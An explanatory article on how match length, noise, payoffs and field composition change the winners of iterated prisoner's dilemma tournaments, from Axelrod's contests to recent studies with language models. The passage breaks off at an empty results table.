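# How termination probability, noise, payoffs and population mix change the outcomes of language-model tournaments

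## What is a language-model tournament, and which of its settings could change the result?

A language-model tournament is an experiment in which researchers have large language models play a simple game against one another or against short computer programs. The game is nearly always the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose again and again whether to cooperate or defect. The format dates to 1979, when the American political scientist Robert Axelrod invited scholars to submit programs for such a contest. Researchers now use models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other developers in place of the submitted programs. They study which models score best, which cooperate, and which ways of playing would spread if players copied those who did well.

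The organizer of such a tournament has to decide in advance how long a match lasts, whether noise can alter moves, how many points each outcome earns, which players take part, and what happens to the low scorers. Published studies make these choices differently, which may explain much of the disagreement between their results.

### The game and its payoffs

In a single round each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Four payoffs define the game, and each has a customary letter. A player who defects against a cooperator receives T, the temptation. Two cooperators each receive R, the reward, and two defectors each receive P, the punishment. A player who cooperates against a defector receives S, the sucker's payoff. Most studies use the values from Axelrod's tournaments:

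| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Player defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry explains the dilemma this ordering creates. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects. Defection is therefore better in either case, but two players who both defect get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

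When the game is repeated, the payoffs must also satisfy 2R > T + S, a condition that Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) impose in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*. Without it, two players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating throughout. With the usual values, each player who takes turns gets 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 from steady cooperation.

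In a repeated game, a player can answer a defection by defecting in later rounds, so a defection that gains points now may lose more points afterwards. A player's score is its total over all rounds or its average per round. Steady mutual cooperation gives 3 points per round and steady mutual defection gives 1. A player can average more than 3 only against an opponent that keeps cooperating even when the player defects.

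### The fixed strategies

A strategy is a rule that picks the next move from the history of the match. Seven simple strategies recur in the experiments, as opponents for the models or as baselines for comparison. The definitions below follow *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), except for the two unconditional strategies.

| Strategy | First move | Afterwards |
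|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | Defects in every round |
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperates in every round |
| Tit for Tat | Cooperate | Copies the opponent's previous move |
| Suspicious Tit for Tat | Defect | Copies the opponent's previous move |
| Generous Tit for Tat | Cooperate | Copies the opponent's previous move, but forgives a defection with a fixed probability (here 10%) |
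| Grim Trigger | Cooperate | Cooperates until the opponent defects once, then defects for the rest of the match |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | Cooperate | Repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3, changes it after earning 1 or 0 |

Small differences between these rules can have large effects on a match. Two Tit for Tat players cooperate throughout. If one of them opens with a defection, as Suspicious Tit for Tat does, they take turns defecting, as described above, and each averages 2.5 points per round. If Grim Trigger plays Suspicious Tit for Tat instead, both defect from the third round on.

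### Two ways to enter a language model

In the move-by-move design, researchers ask the model for its choice in every round. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) wrote out the payoff table as rules, added a record of the rounds so far, and asked the model which option it chose next. The options had neutral labels such as J and F. Payne and Alloui-Cros also told the model how likely the match was to end after each round, and asked for a written justification before each move, which gave them almost 32,000 decisions with reasons. The largest study of this kind, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), tested 25 models on 38 games, including the prisoner's dilemma.

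In the strategy-writing design, the model writes a complete plan in advance and a program then plays it. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies in plain English with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. They collected 25 strategies per attitude for each model and prompt style, and had ChatGPT-4o translate all of them into Python. Each player in their tournaments has an attitude, and before each match it draws one of the 25 strategies for that attitude at random, so the tournaments compare attitudes rather than individual strategies.

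*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes three claims in favour of writing strategies in advance: models reason better about a general plan than about a string of past moves, people can read and test a program before anyone uses it, and the design needs far fewer calls to the model. The 2025 tournament illustrates the third claim. A contest among 75 strategies has 75 × 74 / 2 = 2,775 matches. At 1,000 rounds a match and two calls a round, move-by-move play would take 5.55 million calls for a single run, while writing and translating 75 strategies takes about 150.

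The claim about reasoning is more dated. It relies on *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors against opponents with simple habits, such as always making the same move or copying the model's last one. The models missed many of these patterns, and GPT-3 did little better than guessing even against an opponent that always made the same move. GPT-4 already did well on some of them, though. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 would not forgive a prisoner's dilemma partner that had defected only once, and they ruled out an inability to predict the partner's moves as the cause. All of these models are now old, so the rock-paper-scissors results are weak grounds for expecting current models to misread a ten-round history.

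Strategy-writing also has a weakness of its own, which is that somebody has to turn the prose into code. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the 2025 experiment on four newer models and used one translator per developer, so a difference between developers could reflect coding skill as well as disposition. In a follow-up on four Chinese models, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, gave all the translation to GPT-5.4 Mini. All-cooperative populations were then the most common end state in 6 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. When he checked with a different translator, the count was 9 of 12. He puts the change down to near-ties between cooperative and neutral strategies, and the share of aggressive outcomes held up better. (He also writes that the original study had each model translate its own strategies.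 That is a slip, since ChatGPT-4o did the work for both.)

One design records what a model does when it faces a particular history of play, while the other records the plan it recommends when instructed to take a particular attitude. A written strategy can react to its opponent, but only in ways the model anticipated when writing it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses a hybrid design, in which models write a new program for each ten-round match and can read the program their opponent used in the previous match.

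### The settings and their usual values

Researchers either fix the number of rounds in a match or end the match after each round with a termination probability p, which makes the average length 1/p. A match then averages ten rounds at 10%, four at 25%, and one and a third at 75%. Whether the players know when the last round will come matters as much as the number of rounds, because nobody can retaliate after it.

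Noise is a fixed chance that a player's chosen move turns into the opposite one. Willis and colleagues set it at 10% per player per round in half of their conditions. Since the errors are independent, both moves go through as intended with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so about one round in five contains at least one error. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* reports a contest among 176 programs with 200-turn matches, and a second version with 5% noise.

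Payoffs vary least, although Akata and colleagues use unusual values of T = 10, R = 8, P = 5 and S = 0. Both conditions still hold, but mutual defection gives each player more than half of what mutual cooperation does, compared with a third under the usual values.

A tournament's field is the set of strategies in it and the number of copies of each. Fields range from a single opponent to hundreds. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), one model plays each of four fixed policies in turn, while Singh and colleagues used 240 classical strategies.

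The last setting is the rule that turns scores into a result. In a round robin, every entrant plays every other and the organisers rank them by average score. Replicator dynamics is an equation for a very large population, in which each strategy's share grows or shrinks in proportion to how far its score is above or below the average. The Moran process is a random counterpart for a small population. At each step, one player, picked with probability proportional to its score, is copied, and the copy replaces a player picked at random, until only one strategy remains. A tournament may also use its own rule, as Payne and Alloui-Cros did when they resized each group after every phase according to the square of its relative score.

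| Study | Design | Match length | Starting field | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akata and colleagues | Move by move | 10 rounds, announced | 5 models, 3 simple strategies | None |
| Singh and colleagues | Move by move | 50 rounds, announced, or p = 5% | Models and 240 classical strategies | None |
| Affonso | Move by move | 10 rounds, announced | 25 models and fixed strategies | None |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | Move by move | p = 10%, 25% or 75%, at most 30 rounds | 24 players, in most runs 2 each of 12 types | Squared relative score, 5 phases |
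| Willis and colleagues | Strategy-writing | 1,000 rounds | 12 players, 4:4:4 or 8:2:2 | Moran process, 100 runs |
| Zúñiga Bolívar, both studies | Strategy-writing | 1,000 rounds | 12 players, 4:4:4 or 8:2:2 | Moran process, 500 runs |

The ratios in the last two rows give the numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral players at the start.

### Scoring well, beating an opponent and surviving

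A claim that a model "won" can mean that it had the highest average score, outscored its opponents head to head, or survived selection. These criteria give different winners more often than one might expect.

Average scores and head-to-head results can rank players differently. Tit for Tat took first place on points in Axelrod's first tournament without winning a match (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015, *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*). The gap between two players' scores changes only in rounds where one defects and the other cooperates, by 5 points each time. Tit for Tat cooperates first and then copies its opponent's previous move, so without noise it defects as often as its opponent or one time fewer. It therefore ties every match or loses by 5 points. Singh and colleagues report wins and score margins for their models, and ranking by wins would put Tit for Tat last or tied for last, whatever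 its total score.

The aggressive strategies in the 2025 strategy-writing study show the reverse case. After ChatGPT-4o revised its own strategies, an aggressive player beat a cooperative one by 2.57 to 2.53 per round, but a cooperative player in the aggressive player's place would have earned 2.99.

Survival in each phase depends on outscoring the other players still in the tournament. In the tournament that Payne and Alloui-Cros ran with a 75% termination probability, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 2.207 points per move and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini averaged 2.171. Gemini grew from 2 players to 16 out of 24, while GPT-4o mini was gone by the third phase. The averages are hard to compare because GPT-4o mini could only have earned its points in the first two phases, when there were still cooperators to play with.

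Studies without selection often report a cooperation rate instead. Affonso found rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A cooperation rate describes how a model behaves, but it doesn't by itself show whether that behaviour earns a high payoff.

### A small tournament worked by hand

An example with three strategies, always defect, always cooperate and Tit for Tat, shows how the mix of strategies in a tournament can decide which one wins. Each match lasts ten rounds, with the usual payoffs and no noise. When always defect plays Tit for Tat, it earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Tit for Tat earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, for a total of 9. In every other match, all ten rounds are the same.

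| Points for the strategy in this row | Against always defect | Against always cooperate | Against Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 10 | 50 | 14 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Tit for Tat | 9 | 30 | 30 |

Suppose every entrant also plays one match against a copy of itself, as in Axelrod's first tournament. With one entrant of each kind, always defect comes first with 10 + 50 + 14 = 74 points. The totals for this field and two larger ones are:

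| Field | Always defect | Always cooperate | Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | **74** | 60 | 69 |
| One of each, plus a second Tit for Tat | 88 | 90 | **99** |
| The same, plus a second always cooperate | **138** | 120 | 129 |

Adding a second Tit for Tat to the one-of-each field puts Tit for Tat in first place, and then adding a second always cooperate puts always defect back in the lead, though no strategy behaves differently in any match. Against each Tit for Tat in the field, Tit for Tat earns 16 points more than always defect does (30 against 14). Always defect earns 20 points more than Tit for Tat against each always cooperate, and 1 point more against each always defect. Tit for Tat therefore outscores always defect only if 16t > 20c + d, where t, c and d are the numbers of Tit for Tat, always cooperate and always defect players. Adding only cooperators to the one-of-each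 field widens always defect's lead, which goes from 5 points to 25 with the first of them.

Self-play can also change the result. Without the match against one's own copy, always defect's score drops by 10 points, while the other two drop by 30 each. Always defect then wins the four-player field 78 to 69 instead of losing it 99 to 88. Payne and Alloui-Cros leave out self-play, so their 24 players meet in 276 matches, one for each pair.

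Always defect beats every opponent of another kind head to head in all three fields, including the one in which it has the lowest total. It can still be eliminated, even when it has the highest total. In the largest field, it has 138 of the five players' 636 points, so in the first step of the Moran process it has a 21.7% chance of being the player copied, barely more than the 20% it would have if scores did not count. It also has a 20% chance of being the player replaced. The probability that another player is copied into its place is therefore 0.2 × 0.783, or about 16%.

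## Did the winner of Axelrod's tournaments depend on who else entered?

In the three-strategy example, adding one entrant moved first place from always defect to Tit for Tat. Tit for Tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments, which had much larger fields, but its first win still depended on two opponents that scored poorly. It would still have won the second after most small changes to the field, but not after large ones.

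### The first tournament

*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports a contest among 14 programs, most of them by people who had published on game theory. Axelrod added a fifteenth, Random, which cooperates half the time. Each program played every other program and a copy of itself in matches of exactly 200 moves, and he ran the round robin five times. Steady mutual cooperation earns each player 600 points in a match, and steady mutual defection earns 200. Tit for Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won with an average of 504.5 points. Nicholas Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi's program came second with 500.4.

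Axelrod called a program nice if it is never the first to defect, at least until the last few moves. Eight of the fifteen programs were nice, and they took the top eight places. Nice programs earn about 600 points from each other, so their order among themselves depended on their scores against the other seven. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, traced most of the differences to two of those seven, which he called kingmakers.

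The more important kingmaker was Leslie Downing's program. It estimates how often the opponent cooperates after its own cooperation and after its own defection, and makes the choice with the best long-run return. Its initial estimates treat the opponent as unresponsive, so it defects on the first two moves. The responses of Tit for Tat and the Tideman–Chieruzzi program led it to estimate that cooperating would score better, and they earned 597 and 601 points from it. The other six nice programs earned between 158 and 309. James Graaskamp's program, the other kingmaker, gave Tit for Tat 597 points and no other nice program more than 433.

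Rapoport and colleagues reprint the full matrix of scores, which makes it possible to drop either program and average what is left:

| Average points per match | All 15 programs | Without Downing | Without Graaskamp | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | **505** | 498 | 498 | 490 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500 | 493 | **514** | 507 |
| Nydegger | 486 | **509** | 490 | **515** |
| Stein and Rapoport | 478 | 498 | 489 | 511 |

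Without Downing's program, which finished tenth, Rudy Nydegger's entry would have won. Without Graaskamp's, which finished ninth, Tideman and Chieruzzi's would have won. With both removed, Tit for Tat would have ranked lowest of the eight nice programs. These results assume that nobody would have written a different program for the smaller field.

Additional entrants could have changed the winner too. Axelrod found three programs that would have beaten Tit for Tat's score of 504.5 points against the same 15 opponents: a version of Downing's program that starts out optimistic (542), Tit for Two Tats (532) and Look Ahead (520), which had won a preliminary tournament. Tit for Two Tats defects only after the opponent has defected twice in a row. Axelrod had mailed it to prospective contestants as a sample entry, but nobody entered it.

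The extra forgiveness would have raised the score because of opponents such as Johann Joss's program, which plays Tit for Tat but defects one time in ten after the opponent has cooperated. Against Tit for Tat, each such defection starts a run of alternating retaliation, and another one at the wrong moment turns the run into mutual defection for the rest of the match. A program that overlooks isolated defections never starts this exchange, but Tit for Tat does, and it averaged only 225 points against Joss's program.

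Chance also affects who wins. The code of the first tournament has not survived, but *Running Axelrod's First Tournament*, from the open-source strategy library Axelrod-Python, rebuilds the entries from their descriptions. The results vary with the random seed, and Tit for Tat wins with some seeds.

### The second tournament

Axelrod sent his analysis of the first contest to everyone who might enter the second. He received 62 entries from six countries, and Random brought the field to 63. Players no longer knew when a match would end. Under the rules, each move had a 0.00346 chance of being the last. Axelrod drew five match lengths in advance (63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 moves) and used them for every pair. Anatol Rapoport submitted Tit for Tat again, and it won again. It averaged 434.7 points, and Danny Champion's program averaged 433.9. Constant mutual cooperation would have earned 453.

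Tit for Two Tats would have won the first tournament if someone had entered it. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, and it came 24th. Two people entered the revised version of Downing's program, and both entries finished in the bottom half.

Most of Tit for Two Tats' drop comes from opponents that had no counterpart in the first tournament. David Gladstein's Tester defects on the first move to see how the opponent responds. If the opponent ever retaliates, Tester cooperates once as an apology and then plays Tit for Tat. Otherwise it cooperates twice and then defects on every other move. Tit for Two Tats never faces two defections in a row, so it keeps cooperating and alternates between 0 and 3 points. Over an average match of 151 moves that gives about 227 points, compared with the 452 that Tit for Tat earned from Tester. Craig Feathers's Tranquilizer first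 establishes a pattern of mutual cooperation and then defects occasionally. Against it, Tit for Two Tats scored 56 points fewer than Tit for Tat.

The two exploiters, Tester and Tranquilizer, finished only 46th and 27th in the second tournament. Axelrod thought that some contestants had learned from his report on the first tournament to be forgiving, while others had learned to exploit forgiving opponents. The exploiters hurt the forgiving entries but gained little themselves. Because the first tournament partly shaped the entries in the second, it is hard to treat the two wins as independent evidence for Tit for Tat.

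### Axelrod's own tests

Axelrod asked whether the win would have survived a different mix of entries. He first looked for a small set of opponents that could stand in for all 63, and a stepwise regression picked out five. If S with a subscript is a program's score against the entry that finished in that place, its predicted tournament score is:

T = 120.0 + 0.202 S₆ + 0.198 S₃₀ + 0.110 S₃₅ + 0.072 S₄₆ + 0.086 S₂₇

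The last two terms in the prediction are the scores against Tester and Tranquilizer. The predicted scores correlate with the real ones at r = 0.979, so scores against five opponents account for 96% of the variation in the real scores.

Axelrod then recalculated the tournament results six times. In five of these replays he made one representative's term count five times as much, and in the sixth he did the same with the part of each score that the equation leaves unexplained. Tit for Tat came first in five of the six. The exception was the replay that gave extra weight to Revised State Transition, the 30th-placed program, which is easily exploited by programs that cooperate early. Robert Leyland's program won that replay by about 815 points to 794, after finishing 49th in the real tournament. It starts by cooperating and then tests how much it can defect without being punished.

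The replays are a milder test than the count of five out of six suggests, although Axelrod called the result very strong. Three of the five representatives are nice, and every nice program scores 453 against each of them. Giving them more weight cannot change the order of the nice programs, so in two of the replays Tit for Tat kept its real-tournament lead of 0.85 points over Champion. In the replay of the unexplained part, its lead was about half a point, according to the published figures. The replays also add no new opponents.

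In his other test, Axelrod let the mix of entries change over 1,000 simulated generations, using a step-by-step version of the replicator dynamics. As the low scorers dwindled, the survivors increasingly met each other. By the fiftieth generation, the bottom third of the entries had almost vanished.

Paul Harrington's program shows why a good first result may not last. It had finished eighth, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice. It plays a variant of Tit for Tat, but defects on move 37 and then increasingly often, unless the opponent retaliates immediately. Its share grew for about 200 generations, but by then the programs it exploited were dying out. Its score fell behind those of the nice programs, and it was extinct by generation 1,000. Tit for Tat kept its lead throughout and was still growing faster than any other program at the end.

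The simulation is good evidence that exploiting weak opponents stops working once those opponents are gone. It is weaker evidence of Tit for Tat's advantage over other nice programs. Nice programs all earn 3 points a round from each other, so the differences between their scores shrink as the exploiters disappear.

### The 2025 reproduction

Axelrod published the results of one run of his second tournament, which had many random elements. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, ran it 25,000 times. They started from the Fortran code of all 63 programs, which survives online in a version documented in Axelrod's *TourExec-Doc* (1993). The final code behind the published results is lost. Knight and colleagues changed the programs only where modern compilers required it, called them from Python, and used Axelrod's payoffs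 and his five match lengths.

Tit for Tat, Axelrod's published winner, won about 63% of the reruns, and Otto Borufsen's program, listed as k42r, won about 31%. Seven other programs won the rest, led by Harrington's with 2.3%. Tit for Tat averaged 2.878 points per move, almost exactly Axelrod's 434.7 points divided by 151 moves, and Borufsen's program averaged 2.861.

Borufsen's program finished third in 1980. It normally plays much like Tit for Tat, with added routines for getting out of both mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 moves it checks the opponent's record and switches to defection if the opponent looks random or mostly uncooperative.

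The other rankings held up reasonably well. Forty of the 63 programs changed place, mostly by one to three positions. Champion's program fell from second to twelfth after Knight and colleagues corrected a variable that could carry its value over from one match to the next. It is unknown whether that bug affected the original result. They also refitted the equation for the five representatives and found that it explains 95.7% of the variation. They compare this with Axelrod's 97.9%, but that figure is r, not r². Its square is about 96%, so the match is nearly exact.

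Knight and colleagues next asked what would have happened if Axelrod had received more entries. The Axelrod-Python library holds 209 strategies that were not in the original field. They added every possible single newcomer, then every pair, triple and quadruple, and recorded the winner of each enlarged tournament:

| Newcomers added | Number of fields | Tit for Tat wins | Borufsen's program wins | A newcomer wins |
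|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 84.7% | 14.8% | 0% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 71.7% | 26.9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 60.8% | 36.6% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75.4% | 21.7% | 1.8% |

Knight and colleagues read the first row as a sign that a newcomer raises Tit for Tat's chances of winning above the 63% in the reruns. But the two percentages measure different things. The 63% is the share of repeated runs of one field that Tit for Tat won, so it includes random variation between runs. The 84.7% is the share of fields it won, 177 out of 209, with one winner per field based on scores from 250 repetitions of every match length. The rise at four newcomers is also puzzling after the steady fall up to three, and they do not explain it. The table does support the view that a few newcomers rarely win against this field but can decide which of the original programs comes first.

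Tit for Tat does lose first place after larger changes to the field. One test added the strategies from a 2012 tournament by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, which featured zero-determinant strategies. These can enforce a fixed linear relation between the two players' scores. A generous zero-determinant strategy won with 2.834 points per move, Borufsen's program came second with 2.825, and Tit for Tat came fourth with 2.812. Most zero-determinant strategies finished further down the table.

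Knight and colleagues also ran all 272 strategies together. The best original entry, Borufsen's, finished 16th with 2.735 points per move against the winner's 2.802. Most of the strategies above it came from automated training. They cooperate with each other and, unlike Tit for Tat, exploit weaker opponents. Their ranking also depends on the field, since their developers trained them against more than 170 opponents from largely the same library.

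Noise changes the ranking even when the entrants stay the same. With a 1% chance that a move is flipped, the average cooperation rate among the original 63 fell from 75% to 65%. Tit for Tat lost first place and finished below Borufsen's program, which was tenth. Axelrod had reported the opposite for his first tournament, where Tit for Tat won again when players misread 1% of their opponents' moves. That tournament had different entrants and a different kind of error, since a misread move leaves the two players with different records of the match. In the 272-strategy field, the best original entry moved up to 5th place at 1% noise and 3rd at 5%. Some of the more elaborate 1980 programs seem to have had safeguards they had little reason to use in a noiseless, mostly cooperative field. Knight and colleagues add that the comparison is unfair to the original contestants, who would probably have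 written different programs if they had expected errors.

### Does a different format change the winner?

Rapoport and colleagues argued in 2015 that Tit for Tat's success depended on the tournament's format, scoring rule and payoffs. To test the format, they took the score matrix of the first tournament and assigned its 15 programs to three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways. The winner of each group went on to a final round robin. Tit for Tat reached the final most often, in 42.1% of cases, but won only 11.0% of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30.0%, and William Stein and Amnon Rapoport's won 24.8%. Amnon Rapoport is the lead author of the 2015 critique and is not the Anatol Rapoport who submitted Tit for Tat.

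The finalists are nearly always nice programs, which cooperate with each other almost to the end, so small differences in score decide the finals. Against Tit for Tat, both of the more successful programs earned 600 points and Tit for Tat earned 595. Defecting on each of the last two moves would produce those totals. The defector gets 5 and then 1, the same 6 points it would have earned from two rounds of cooperation, while Tit for Tat gets 0 and then 1. In one final that Rapoport and colleagues describe, Tit for Tat finished within a single point of the winner. When they matched the eight nice programs alone, Stein and Rapoport's won and Tit for Tat tied for last, but all eight totals in the printed scores are within five points of each other, out of about 4,790.

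The format therefore matters, mainly because it puts nice programs together in a final where only the end of the match can separate them. A program can exploit the end of the match only if it knows which move is last. Programs in the second tournament did not know this, and Rapoport and colleagues did not try their format there.

Their other argument is about the scoring. They found almost no correlation (−0.10) between a program's rank by points and its rank by matches won. In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, the correlation was −0.45.

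The 2025 reproduction by Knight and colleagues answers little of this, because it kept Axelrod's payoffs, round robin and ranking by average points. It showed that Tit for Tat's second win was not a fluke under those rules. Knight and colleagues also changed the entrants and the noise, which Rapoport and colleagues had left alone in their re-analysis, and the results support the broader claim that Tit for Tat's success is conditional.

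### Why theory expects no universal winner

Axelrod proved that no strategy is best against every opponent when matches are likely to be long. Against Always Defect, the best reply is to defect from the first move. Against Grim Trigger, the best reply is to cooperate throughout, since one defection gains 2 points and then loses 2 points in every later round. A strategy must choose its first move before it has seen its opponent play, so it will choose wrongly against one of the two. Which mistake loses more points depends on how many opponents of each kind there are.

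That leaves open whether some strategy could resist newcomers once everybody used it. Axelrod called a strategy collectively stable if no single newcomer can score more against it than its users score against each other, and he showed that Tit for Tat is collectively stable when matches are long enough. The definition still allows a newcomer to score exactly the same. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) showed in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that such ties matter. A pure strategy is one that never chooses at random.

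Tit for Tat makes a good example. Suppose that the chance of a match ending is 10% after each round, so that steady cooperation is worth 30 points on average. Three strategies then earn the following expected totals:

| Expected points for the strategy in this row | Against Tit for Tat | Against Tit for Two Tats | Against Suspicious Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 30 | 30 | 23.7 |
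| Tit for Two Tats | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Suspicious Tit for Tat | 26.3 | 32 | 10 |

In a population of Tit for Tat players, a few who play Tit for Two Tats behave just like the rest. Everyone cooperates and earns 30, so selection does not keep the newcomers out, and their share can rise or fall by chance. The two strategies differ only when somebody defects. If an occasional Suspicious Tit for Tat player appears, Tit for Tat falls into alternating retaliation with it and earns 23.7. Tit for Two Tats ignores the opening defection, restores cooperation from the second round and earns 27. This gives Tit for Two Tats an advantage, and Tit for Tat cannot regain the share it loses.

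The drift also helps the defector, Suspicious Tit for Tat. It earns only 26.3 against Tit for Tat, less than the residents' 30, so it cannot spread while Tit for Tat is common. Against Tit for Two Tats it earns 32. Once Tit for Two Tats makes up more than about 65% of the population, Suspicious Tit for Tat earns more than the residents and starts to spread.

Always cooperate also earns 30 points in a population of Tit for Tat players, and it can spread there without changing anyone's score. That can let always defect invade. As in the ten-round example, always defect earns 14 points against Tit for Tat but 50 against always cooperate, so it can invade once always cooperate players exceed about 44% of the population.

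A strategy specifies a response to every possible history, but when everyone in a population uses the same pure strategy, only one of those histories ever occurs. One can always write a variant that behaves identically along that history and differently elsewhere, and it will score the same as the original. If a third strategy then appears whose moves lead to a history where the two differ, and the variant's response is better, the variant gains on the original. Boyd and Lorberbaum showed that such a variant and third strategy exist for every pure strategy, provided matches are likely enough to continue. *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* recounts how a series of later papers extended the result.

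García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, show that for every Nash equilibrium (a state in which no player gains by changing strategy alone), some sequence of new strategies destabilises it. In simulations that do not limit the set of possible strategies, populations therefore keep moving between equilibria with different amounts of cooperation. Axelrod's 1,000-generation simulation could not show this because it introduced no new strategies after the start.

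The result depends on players never making mistakes. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* proves that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if players sometimes make errors. Errors eventually lead a population into every possible history, so any difference in a variant's plan will at some point change how it plays and what it scores. A stable strategy must therefore be the best response to itself after every sequence of moves. Always defect meets this condition, since cooperating with a player who will defect whatever happens only loses points.

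## What changes when a match is more likely to end?

Axelrod's proof that Tit for Tat can resist any single newcomer holds only when matches are long enough. If matches end at random, their length depends on the termination probability p. We can find the largest p at which cooperation can last by comparing what a player earns by cooperating with what it earns by defecting.

### How long matches must be for cooperation to hold

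Later rounds count for less because the match may end before they are played. If the match ends after each round with probability p, the second round takes place with probability 1 − p, the third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. The expected number of rounds is 1/p, so a payoff of R in every round adds up to R/p on average.

Suppose both players use Grim Trigger. If both cooperate throughout, each expects R/p. A player who defects in the first round gets T at once, but the opponent then defects for the rest of the match, and the best reply is to defect too and collect P. On average (1 − p)/p rounds follow the first, so defecting is worth T + P(1 − p)/p. Cooperating is at least as good if

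R/p ≥ T + P(1 − p)/p

which simplifies to

1 − p ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the usual payoffs, the right-hand side is 2/4 = 0.5, so Grim Trigger sustains cooperation when p is at most 50%. The calculation is the same in every later round because a match still in progress always has the same expected number of rounds left.

Tit for Tat punishes more mildly, so it needs longer matches. A player can defect against it once, accept one round of punishment while cooperating, and then return to mutual cooperation. That player gets T and then S in place of R twice. The detour does not pay if R + (1 − p)R ≥ T + (1 − p)S, or

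1 − p ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3

Tit for Tat deters permanent defection if the probability of another round is at least 0.5, but deterring defection in every other round requires at least 2/3. It therefore deters both only up to a termination probability of p = 1/3. At p = 40%, steady cooperation with a Tit for Tat player earns an expected 7.5 points, permanent defection earns 6.5, and defecting in every other round earns 7.8. Grim Trigger would still deter both kinds of defection.

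Meeting these conditions does not make cooperation likely. Always Defect is the best reply to itself at every p, so a population of defectors is stable however long the matches are.

### How many Tit for Tat players it takes

A few Tit for Tat players among defectors can still do well if they meet each other often enough. Suppose a share x of a large population plays Tit for Tat, the rest always defect, and players meet at random. Tit for Tat's advantage over always defect, when the opponent plays Tit for Tat, is (R − P)/p − (T − P). Against a defector it loses P − S, once, in the first round. Tit for Tat therefore scores higher if

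x[(R − P)/p − (T − P)] > (1 − x)(P − S)

and solving for x gives the share it needs:

x > (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − P)/p − (T − P)]

With the usual payoffs this is 1/(2/p − 3).

| | p = 10% | p = 25% | p = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected rounds | 10 | 4 | 1.33 |
| Tit for Tat against Tit for Tat | 30 | 12 | 4 |
| Always defect against Tit for Tat | 14 | 8 | 5.33 |
| Tit for Tat against always defect | 9 | 3 | 0.33 |
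| Always defect against always defect | 10 | 4 | 1.33 |
| Share of Tit for Tat needed | 1/17 (5.9%) | 1/5 (20%) | No share is enough |

At p = 75%, always defect earns more than Tit for Tat even when the opponent plays Tit for Tat, so adding cooperators only helps the defectors. Grim Trigger plays like Tit for Tat against these two opponents, so the formula holds for it too. The required share reaches 100% at p = 50%, the same limit as before. In Axelrod's second tournament, where p was 0.00346, the required share would have been about 0.17%, far less than one entry out of 63.

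### The tournaments at 10%, 25% and 75%

Payne and Alloui-Cros varied p in tournaments with language models. The runs described here began with two copies each of one OpenAI model, one Google model and ten classic strategies. Six of the classic strategies were Random, Tit for Tat, Generous Tit for Tat, Suspicious Tit for Tat, Grim Trigger and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. The others were:

- Alternator, which switches between cooperating and defecting.
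- Prober, which opens with a cooperation, a defection and another cooperation, then plays Tit for Tat if the opponent has kept cooperating and defects for good if not.
- Gradual, which answers each new defection with as many defections as the opponent has made so far, then cooperates twice.
- Bayesian, which estimates how likely the opponent is to be Tit for Tat, Grim Trigger, always cooperate or always defect, and plays the best reply to the likeliest.

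None of the ten always defects. The prompt gave the model the value of p, the payoffs and up to 20 moves of history, and told it to maximise its total score. The 30-round cap on matches matters little. Even at p = 10%, only 4.7% of matches reach round 30, and the cap cuts the average length only from 10 rounds to 9.6.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran the 10% and 25% settings with an older pair of models and again with a newer pair, and the 75% setting only with the newer pair. They ran each condition once. The models' cooperation rates, over all their moves, were:

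| Model | p = 10% | p = 25% | p = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
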